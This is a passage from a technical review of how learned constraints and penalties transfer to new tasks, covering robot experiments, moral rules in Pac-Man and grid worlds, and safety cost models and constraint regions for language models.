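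On the source task, the GAIL baseline did as well as Anwar and colleagues' constraint. After the transfer, only the agents with the constraint performed as well as an expert. The agents with either baseline never broke the rule, but they were so overcautious that they earned less than an agent trained without any rule, even though evaluation runs ended at the first violation.

This may not be a clear win for constraints over penalties, because Anwar and colleagues seem to have used the GAIL penalty as a constraint too, with a new multiplier. They write that they transferred the rules by solving the constrained problem with the learned ζ. If so, the penalty wasn't too small for the new reward, but it may have failed because of its values on permitted states. A classifier that can't tell the agent from the expert outputs about 0.5 everywhere both of them go, so every harmless step has a cost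 of 0.5. Over the Point robot's 150-step runs that adds up to 75, and with a budget near zero the multiplier would keep rising until the task reward hardly mattered. Anwar and colleagues' own method avoids this by pushing ζ towards 1.

### The same robots with another method

Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with ten seeds and a new way of learning the rule. A neural network describes each state and action with several features, each a number between 0 and 1 with its own weight. A feature's weight goes up when the agent shows that feature more than the expert does. The agent trains on the task reward minus the weighted sum of the features.

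The function that Baert and colleagues transfer includes the weights, which are the multipliers from the source task. It is therefore a complete penalty, although they call it a cost function. On the new robots, they used it as a cost and trained the agents with the same multiplier algorithm that Anwar and colleagues used. Hugessen and colleagues later proposed essentially this combination, learning a penalty and then reusing it as a constraint, but didn't test it.

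Baert and colleagues' learned penalty transferred to both robots. Agents using it did slightly better than agents with a constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method, and much better than agents with two other learned rules. This gives some support to the claim that learning a penalty instead of a constraint loses nothing, but the two leading methods also differ in other ways. For example, Baert and colleagues pre-train their network to compress and reconstruct trajectories, which raised the reward on most of the source tasks. Their method's main advantage is that it can handle actions with random outcomes, which shouldn't have mattered here because the simulated robots have deterministic dynamics.

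One of the two weaker rules came from a GAIL-based baseline like the one in the earlier experiment. It led to many more violations than the best method, whereas Anwar and colleagues had found that the baseline led to none. Both experiments used the same robots and the same true rule, so the difference probably comes from implementation details. In the journal version, Baert and colleagues warn that multiplier methods are sensitive to the multipliers' starting values and learning rates, and that agents may fail to meet even the learned constraint.

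### What remains after the task reward

Both experiments gave the program the task reward. Jang, Song and Park withheld it in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*. Their program first uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a single overall reward from the demonstrations. It then looks for the task reward that comes closest to producing the same behaviour by itself, and treats the rest of the overall reward as the constraint.

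Engineers still have to decide which features the task reward may use. For a robot carrying an object on a tray, Jang and colleagues let the task reward use only the positions of the tray and the goal. A preference for keeping the object upright can't be expressed using only those positions, so it becomes part of the remainder.

In a new task, the agent treats the negative of the remainder as a cost c. With r for the new task reward, the program solves

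min over λ, max over π of the average over steps of r − λ(c − ξ),

where ξ is the highest cost of any step in the demonstrations. This limit makes every demonstrated step acceptable, but a single odd step in the demonstrations would loosen it for all later tasks. As usual with a multiplier, the limit applies only on average. As in the experiment by Baert and colleagues, the program learns the rule as part of a reward, and the agent reuses it with a new multiplier.

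Jang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 32 demonstrations of each:

- A tray had to carry an object to a goal without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. The demonstrations used a bar, and the tests added two new objects and random starts and goals.
- A small robot had to reach a goal while staying between 0.1 and 0.15 units from a wall. The tests used 100 new curved walls.
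- A bar had to wipe a surface while pressing on it with at least a set force. The tests used 100 new curved surfaces.

Jang and colleagues compared their method with five others, including Anwar and colleagues' method and versions of GAIL and a related imitation method that kept the task reward separate. Another kept every feature within the range it had in the demonstrations. Jang and colleagues' method had the lowest violation rate in all three tasks and usually reached the goal. Anwar and colleagues' method often failed to reach the goal in the tray task, and it broke the rule more often than Jang and colleagues' method in the other two.

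### The figure of 72 per cent

In their abstract, Jang and colleagues report task-success rates up to 72 per cent higher than those of the next best method. This figure comes from the tray task alone. It is the largest gap they found there, between their method and Anwar and colleagues' when the tray carries one of the new objects. A run counted as a success if the tray and the object both reached the goal with the object still upright.

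The figure is described in the results section as a difference between success rates, so it probably means 72 percentage points. Jang and colleagues' method never succeeded in more than 89.1 per cent of runs, so the other method in that comparison can't have succeeded in more than about 17 per cent. The gap was much smaller in easier conditions. Anwar and colleagues' method and two of the other baselines did about equally well when starts and goals resembled the demonstrations, and their success rates fell sharply only with new objects.

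The agents used both learned functions as constraints, so the figure shows the effect of what each function contains, not the difference between a constraint and a penalty. To see why the baselines failed, Jang and colleagues measured the correlation between each learned function and the true task reward in 100 simple reaching tasks. The correlation was near zero for their own method but high for the baselines, whose functions therefore still contained parts of the old task. Those parts could pull the agent in the wrong direction on a new task.

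Jang and colleagues also ran trials on a real robot arm. The arm learned from 16 demonstrations to carry a bar-shaped object on a tray, and then carried a T-shaped one without tilting it far. In a second trial, it moved a ball along new curved walls at the right distance. They describe these trials as demonstrations and give no success rates. In the tray trial, the robot trained on the real objects, and a motorized device set them upright whenever they tipped over or fell off. Such violations during re-tuning are acceptable with a plastic block but wouldn't be with a cup of hot coffee.

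### Later tests

A learned constraint can also transfer without being weighted against a reward. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) describes a robot that learned to avoid four cups and then received new starting points and goals. The constraint directly adjusts a simple motion towards the new goal so that the robot goes around the forbidden region. There is no multiplier to fit, and no reward can outweigh the constraint. The robot avoided the cups in the new task too, but they were in the same places, and the demonstrations had already shown the robot how to get past them.

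Cho and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the tray experiment, tested that experiment's method again in 2025. It was one of the competing methods that broke the true rule in most runs in new environments. One task was again wiping a surface, but the rule was harder. The robot had to press throughout in 2023, but in 2025 it had to press only between two points and avoid contact elsewhere, so whether it should press depended on how far it had got.

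The results also changed because Cho and colleagues used a stricter measure. Jang and colleagues measured the share of time steps that broke the rule, whereas Cho and colleagues counted a whole run as a violation if any step did. If one step in a run of 60 breaks the rule, the violation rate is 1.7 per cent by the first measure and 100 per cent by the second. Cho and colleagues therefore also report how severe the violations were, and their temporal formulas did best by that measure too.

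They also tried their method on a real arm that had to slide a peg into a shallow hole. The program had learned the rule in simulation with holes tilted by up to 10 degrees, and the real arm inserted the peg into holes tilted by 90, 60 and −25 degrees. Each new policy needed four hours of training and up to 10,000 steps with the real arm. These were again demonstrations, and they reported no success rates.

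Work from 2026 has concentrated on learning constraints more accurately. Zhang and colleagues didn't transfer a constraint to new tasks or bodies, but their results show how easily a method can misjudge even a simple one. They gave a rival method the form of the rule, a limit on horizontal position, so it had to estimate only one number. The true limit was −3 for both robots. The rival's estimate was −1.23 for HalfCheetah, which rules out 1.77 units of safe ground, and −3.99 for an Ant, which allows almost one unit of forbidden ground. On a new task near the limit, HalfCheetah would fail by being too cautious and the Ant by breaking the rule. Zhang and colleagues' own method estimated −2.98 for HalfCheetah and −2.05 for the Ant, the second of which is much too strict.

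### How the studies compare

| Study | True rule | What changed | How the agent used the learned rule | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | Limit on position | Body, and in one case the reward | Constraint, new multiplier | 5 |
| Baert and colleagues | Limit on position | Body, and in one case the reward | Constraint, new multiplier | 10 |
| Jang and colleagues | Tilt, distance or force | Objects, surfaces, starts and goals | Constraint, new multiplier | Not given |
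| Cho and colleagues | Order of events, or contact | Layouts, surfaces and tilt | Constraint, new multiplier | 5 or 10 |
| Yue and colleagues | Forbidden cells or a limit on position | Size of the reward, random moves or sensor noise | Fixed penalty, or constraint with new multiplier | 3 |

None of these studies compares the same learned function as a fixed penalty, a re-tuned penalty and a constraint. Yue and colleagues come closest, but they used one learned function for the fixed penalty and a different one for the constraint. Kim and colleagues measured how accurately a shared constraint matched the true one, and Hugessen and colleagues tested their method only on the source task. For most of the learned rules in the table, we know how well they worked with a new multiplier but not how well they would have worked without one.

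A re-tuned penalty and a constraint with a multiplier are equivalent during training, so the remaining comparisons are between a fixed penalty weight and a refitted one, and between a refitted weight and a rule that removes forbidden moves altogether, as the robot with the cups effectively does.

Most of the evidence on new bodies concerns a single boundary line at −3, which Anwar and colleagues, Baert and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all use in their experiments. Baert and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly use simple constraints on location, and call for rules that involve several objects.

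A rule against crossing a line is easy to transfer because it means the same for every body that has a position, and a slow robot can avoid crossing from almost any state that isn't already forbidden. For the Point robot, the network received only positions as input, so it could only have learned a rule about position. A rule about stopping distance would be a harder test.

The experiments rarely changed the reward in a way that would test whether a learned penalty was still large enough to deter violations. Jang and colleagues changed the object or the surface but apparently kept the same form of reward for reaching the goal. The Ant with disabled legs also kept its old reward. The Point robot had a different reward, but nobody measured how much reward a violation earned compared with the source task. Only Yue and colleagues raised the reward step by step, and they did so in a single small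 grid.

### Seeds and caution

With only three or five seeds, a method whose results vary this much could look safe or dangerous by luck. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Ant robot agents using the constraint from one competing method broke the rule in an average of 87.5 steps out of 1,000, with a spread of 117 across ten seeds. If that spread is a standard deviation, as it is in their maze tests, the standard error of the mean would be about 52 with five seeds and 68 with three.

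Jang and colleagues generated 6,000 test environments for the tray task, so we know a good deal about how well a given learned rule works. But they don't say how many times they repeated the learning, so even with this many environments we can't tell how often the method would produce a rule that good.

All five studies in the table report reward or goal completion as well as violations, which would reveal an agent that stays safe by doing nothing. In one of Zhang and colleagues' mazes, for example, an imitation method broke the rule in only 0.1 per cent of steps but reached the goal from just 5 of 20 starting points. A planner using their constraint reached the goal from about 18, with violations in 8.5 per cent of steps.

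Reward on one new task is still affected only by the caution that matters for that task. Comparing the learned rule with the true one everywhere avoids this problem. In the mazes, Zhang and colleagues divide the area forbidden under both rules by the area forbidden under either. The result is 1 for a perfect match and falls when the learned rule forbids permitted positions or permits forbidden ones. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 and 0.38 for two other methods. But for every method they marked the 15 per cent of positions with the highest scores as forbidden, so no method could lose points for forbidding too large an area overall.

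### The experiment that is missing

In a decisive experiment, programs would learn the rule once and then use it in several ways. The experiment could start with one set of expert demonstrations in a grid like those of Yue and colleagues. One program would learn a cost function with a multiplier, and another would learn a penalty without one. The true cost function would serve as a control, because any failure with it must come from how the agent uses the rule.

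Each of the three functions would then stay fixed while new agents used it in the target task in four ways:

- as a penalty with exactly the weight it had in the source task
- as a penalty with a larger weight, set in advance from a known limit on the target's rewards
- as a cost with a new multiplier
- as a list of forbidden moves, wherever the cost exceeds a threshold chosen on the source task

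The goal reward would rise in five steps, from its source value to ten times that value, with everything else unchanged. With ten seeds, this makes 600 training runs, which is a small amount of computing for a grid. Each learned function would be used in all four ways, so one that happened to be unusually good or bad would affect all four results. Comparing the uses would therefore take fewer seeds than comparing separately learned functions.

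Later rounds would change the goal, the dynamics and the body one at a time. At least one rule should depend on speed, and its demonstrations should come from both a vehicle with good brakes and one with poor brakes. The researchers would record the share of runs with a violation, the reward relative to the best safe policy, and a map of what each rule wrongly forbids or permits. They would also count violations during training on the target task.

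Comparing the two learned functions when agents use them in the same way would show whether the failures that Yue and colleagues found came from how the agents used the penalties or from how the program learned them. If the larger penalty did as well as the new multiplier at every reward level, engineers could skip the re-tuning whenever they know how much reward a new task can give. If agents were reliably safe only when the forbidden moves were removed, the important difference would be between banning moves and penalizing them, even with a penalty that adjusts itself.

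## Moral rules and language models

The learned rules described so far concern things a robot can measure, such as its position or the tilt of a tray. A rule like "do not deceive" is harder to transfer because the program has to recognise deception in situations unlike those it learned from, and because people consider some lies justified. Even so, researchers have tried to get programs to learn social and ethical rules from behaviour, mostly in simple games.

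### Pac-Man without eating ghosts

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, taught a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The same experiment appears in their 2019 paper, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each dot, 200 for eating a vulnerable ghost and 500 for clearing the maze. The team trained an agent with a penalty of 1,000 points per ghost eaten, made it move at random 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error, and recorded 100 of its games instead of games by human players.

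Inverse reinforcement learning inferred a weight from these games for each of four events: eating a dot, winning, eating a ghost and losing. The largest weight, a negative one, was on eating a ghost. A new agent trained on these weights ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,269 points, out of a maximum of 1,370 possible without eating ghosts. An agent trained on the game's own points averaged 1,676.

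Another program, the orchestrator, decides at every step which of these two agents controls Pac-Man. It weights the learned reward by w, which the user chooses, and the game's points by 1 − w. Pac-Man ate many ghosts when w was 0.215 or less and almost none when w was above 0.22. At moderate weights, the orchestrator used the points-seeking agent when no ghost was vulnerable and the other agent whenever one was.

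The weight works much like a fixed penalty. On the scale the orchestrator used, eating a ghost loses about 930 points under the learned reward and earns 200 in the game. If eating a ghost had no other effects, these would cancel at a w of about 0.18, fairly close to the observed tipping point. If the game gave 400 points for a ghost, they would cancel at about 0.30, so an orchestrator with a w of 0.25 would let Pac-Man eat ghosts again. Noothigattu and colleagues didn't test a changed game.

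Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) object in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that the learned reward isn't a moral standard, because it mixes the penalty for eating ghosts with rewards for playing well. This mixing also matters for transfer, because an agent that reused the whole reward in another game would carry over part of the old task, as the weaker methods did in the tray experiment.

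Other early methods also use rewards. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017) adds a reward for moves that human behaviour suggests are ethical. One of its simulations involves rescuing people, a duty that a list of forbidden moves can't easily express. *MORAL* (2022) combines several reward functions and infers their weights through active learning, so the user doesn't have to set them by hand.

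### Penalties in a new grid

In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) applied the constraints they had learned to new environments. These "soft constraints" are penalties that the program subtracts from the task reward, and they have no budget. In the paper's nine-by-nine grids, the program loses 4 points for a straight move, earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 50 for breaking a rule. A rule can forbid a particular cell, a direction of movement or a cell colour (blue or green).

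The program first learned penalties from 50 demonstrations in one grid. Glazier and colleagues then changed the start, the goal and the positions of the coloured and forbidden cells, and gave the program 50 demonstrations in the new grid. Across 50 random grids, a program that began with the old penalties learned faster than one that began from scratch, earned more reward and matched the demonstrations more closely. The old penalties were a useful starting point, but the new demonstrations could have corrected any that no longer applied. The goal reward also stayed the same size, so the experiment didn't test whether the penalties would still outweigh a larger reward.

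Glazier and colleagues also describe a way to turn a penalty into a ban. The program estimates the probability that something is forbidden as

1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ)/σ)),

where σ measures how much rewards vary in the grid. They got the best results in a comparison with Scobee and Sastry's method by treating anything with a probability of at least 0.6 as forbidden, which means any penalty above about 1.4σ. They used this threshold only for evaluation. An engineer could also apply it before moving a rule to a new task, and no reward there could then override the rule.

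### Recognising the same act elsewhere

A penalty on blue cells, unlike a penalty on one particular cell, still makes sense after the blue cells move. Similarly, "eating a ghost" means the same in any maze. Both studies gave the program these features in advance, so it only had to learn which ones mattered.

Whether a sentence deceives depends on what the speaker believes and what the listener is likely to conclude, so deception has no ready-made feature for a program to detect. Checking whether the sentence is true isn't enough, because true statements can mislead and false ones can be honest mistakes or lines in a play. A program that learns from conversations between honest people may pick up on something that merely accompanies honesty there, such as cautious wording. It would then misjudge a confident but honest speaker in a new setting, whether it had stored the rule as a constraint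 or as a penalty.

### Justified exceptions

Glazier and colleagues explain their use of penalties with the example of breaking the speed limit in an emergency. Even if a ban transferred perfectly to a new task, it would keep a driver at the limit when a bleeding passenger needs urgent care to survive. A penalty allows the driver to speed if the emergency is serious enough to outweigh it. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), a companion paper, uses a psychological model of human decision-making to balance learned rules against other goals.

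Exceptions in the demonstrations can also help the program find the right penalty. If a driver obeys the speed limit when speeding would gain 10 points but breaks it when speeding would gain 1,000, the penalty must be between 10 and 1,000. Under Scobee and Sastry's method, which doesn't allow for violations, one emergency drive to the hospital would rule out the existence of a speed limit. But the program can estimate the penalty correctly only if the task reward includes the value of reaching the hospital.

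The best argument for a ban is that large rewards often tempt people to do wrong. A ban on lying is meant to stop the salesman who would lie for a big enough commission. An agent can also misjudge a reward. If it is allowed to lie whenever the estimated gain is high enough, it is most likely to lie when it has overestimated the gain.

The size of the gain doesn't reliably separate justified exceptions from unjustified ones. Suppose lying carries a penalty of 100, saving a life is worth 1,000 and making a sale is worth 200. The agent lies in both cases. Raising the penalty to 500 stops it from lying to make that sale, but it would still lie to make a sale worth 600.

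Knoks and Slavkovik discuss someone who has to choose between keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner and saving a drowning child. The child's life matters more here, but the promise still counts, so the person should apologise to the friend afterwards. They say most philosophers accept that other situations can reverse the relative importance of such considerations. Knoks and Slavkovik therefore criticise a system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that puts values in a fixed order and satisfies the highest one first.

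A hard constraint always puts the rule above the task, and a fixed penalty always trades them off at the same rate, so the same objection applies to both. It may be better to write the exception into the rule, as in "keep your promises unless someone's life is in danger". An agent could treat this rule as a hard constraint and still break a promise to save the drowning child. The temporal formulas of Cho and colleagues have a similar structure, since they forbid blue areas only until the agent has reached a green one. To learn such a rule, though, the program needs demonstrations that include emergencies, which are rare, and a feature that identifies them.

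### A separate model of harm

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people give only one overall preference for each pair, the reward model combines any dislike of harmful answers with their other preferences in a single score.

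Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Crowdworkers labeled each answer safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For example, when someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so it tends to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below.

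Dai and colleagues then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its cost within a limit, using a multiplier that rose and fell as in the robot experiments. They first stated the goal as a ban on every harmful answer, but replaced it with a limit on the average cost because a ban is hard to guarantee. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and the model also became more helpful.

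A model trained on a single overall preference became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with the separate cost model. Better labels may explain part of this difference. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time about helpfulness and 67 per cent about safety, but only 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

In another comparison, Dai and colleagues kept the cost model but gave it one of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better but still fell short of the adjustable multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the best multiplier has the same optimal value, so the multiplier may have done better because it changed during training, or because the researchers tried only seven weights.

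These experiments don't test transfer in the sense that the robot studies do, because Dai and colleagues didn't apply a finished cost model to a task with a different reward. Some test prompts were new, but they covered the same categories of harm, and the researchers fitted the multiplier on the same kind of task. Learning the constraint was also easier than in inverse constraint learning, because people labeled which answers were harmful. Later work on language models mostly relies on labels too.

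### Keywords, context and fixed weights

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that the cost model from Safe RLHF reacts to words more than to meaning. In one example, a writer asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer recommends calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF model scored this harmless answer 0.80 and classed it as unsafe, while Pandit and colleagues' model scored it 0.05. The Safe RLHF model also classed a refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal described the request as dangerous and unethical.

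Learning from comparisons can cause similar mistakes. When the program compares two harmless answers, it has to raise the cost score of the slightly less safe one. Five answers produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a harmless answer into the unsafe range. Pandit and colleagues therefore train their cost model on safety labels alone.

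They also replace the multiplier with a fixed weight, which applies only when average harm exceeds the limit. They state that a weight of at least R/ε keeps the excess below ε, where R is the largest possible reward. If rewards can be as low as −R, the weight has to be twice as large. They choose a moderate weight without knowing R, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their results. Human evaluators preferred their model's answers to those from existing methods in about 60 per cent of comparisons.

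They label any answer that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, regardless of who asks or why, and leave rules that depend on intent to future work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training that takes more account of context. The reward comes from a judge that is given the earlier conversation, the intent behind an attempted attack or the unsafe action an agent might take. The judge scores answers to both harmful and harmless requests. Scaling up this part of the training nearly halved the model's refusals of harmless requests.

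Other researchers have kept the separate constraint but changed how the model meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the model to satisfy the constraint with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against violations of the constraint as the model generates text. The second approach could reduce the computation needed to re-tune that balance for a new task.

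### Constraints inside the model

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes a method that is closer to a ban. It builds on the method of Lindner and colleagues, which treats any mixture of safe behaviours as safe. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers as the model processes text. Chen and colleagues learn a many-sided region that contains the numbers for safe text and excludes those for unsafe text. If the numbers leave this region while the model is writing, the program moves them back, changing them as little as it can. This step doesn't use a reward, so no reward can outweigh the rule, but the correction is only approximate.

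Computing the mixtures exactly would take far too long with so many numbers, so Chen and colleagues train a classifier on texts labelled safe or unsafe. Their method loses Lindner and colleagues' guarantee that everything inside the region is safe.

The region was trained on examples of three kinds of attack, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and tested on nine. It reduced the attacks' success rate more than most other defences did, and the model kept its score on a test of general knowledge. This is encouraging evidence that a learned constraint can cover unfamiliar situations. But all nine attacks aim at harmful answers, so the region had to recognise new ways of tricking the model more than new kinds of harm. None of the other defences in this comparison trained the language model with a penalty for harm.

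*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) tested regions of other shapes. Cones gave the best results in nine of 14 categories of harm, and flat-sided regions did best in none. These results measure how well the regions classify further examples from the same dataset.

### Tests on new tasks

No one seems to have published an experiment that learns a rule for a language model and then compares using it as a separate constraint with using it as part of a single reward on unseen tasks. The closest work is *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026), which mainly uses simulated robots. In its setup, people have different goals but share safety rules. A program learns one reward from everybody's preferences and adds it, with a fixed weight, to the reward for a new task.

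Lin and Brown prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward ranks every safe run above every unsafe one if people dislike unsafe steps strongly enough. In ten-step runs where people's own goals are worth at most 1 point per step, their dislike of an unsafe step must exceed 20 points, which is enough to outweigh any difference between their goals over a whole run.

The learned reward still transferred poorly. Performance depended heavily on its weight, and the reward also reflected the goals of whoever had supplied the most data. In one test, people who wanted a robot to stand still contributed ten times as many preferences as people who wanted it to run. The program learned to favor safe runs, but also standing still, which would interfere with a new task that required speed.

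Lin and Brown's solution is to learn a set of skills that people approve of and let the agent combine them in a new task. The agent maximises only the new reward, but it can choose only from these skills. It committed far fewer safety violations than an agent trained on the new reward alone, and Lin and Brown report similar benefits in a preliminary task resembling those given to language models. The results support the case against fixed penalties, but they don't show whether a learned constraint would have worked as well as the skills.

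According to *MoralReason* (2025), Tennant and colleagues trained language models with moral rewards in simple games and found that the learned behaviour extended to similar games. *MoralReason* calls this weak evidence of generalisation because the training was long and the new games were so similar to the old ones.

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) learn from good and bad demonstrations in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*. Despite the title, the rule in their main experiment is a table giving the probability that each move in a five-by-five grid is forbidden. The only language involved is the program's description of each cell. The agent treats the rule as a penalty with a fixed weight of 0.5, and reaching the goal earns 1 point.

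Partway through training, Chua and colleagues added a second dangerous cell and gave the agent new demonstrations that accounted for it. The agent therefore relearned the rule instead of transferring it. Afterwards it entered dangerous cells 1.5 times per run on average, compared with 2.6 times for an agent without a rule. A version using a small language model never entered a dangerous cell, but it reached the goal safely in only 20 per cent of runs. The same language model with a hand-written rule did so in 90 per cent.
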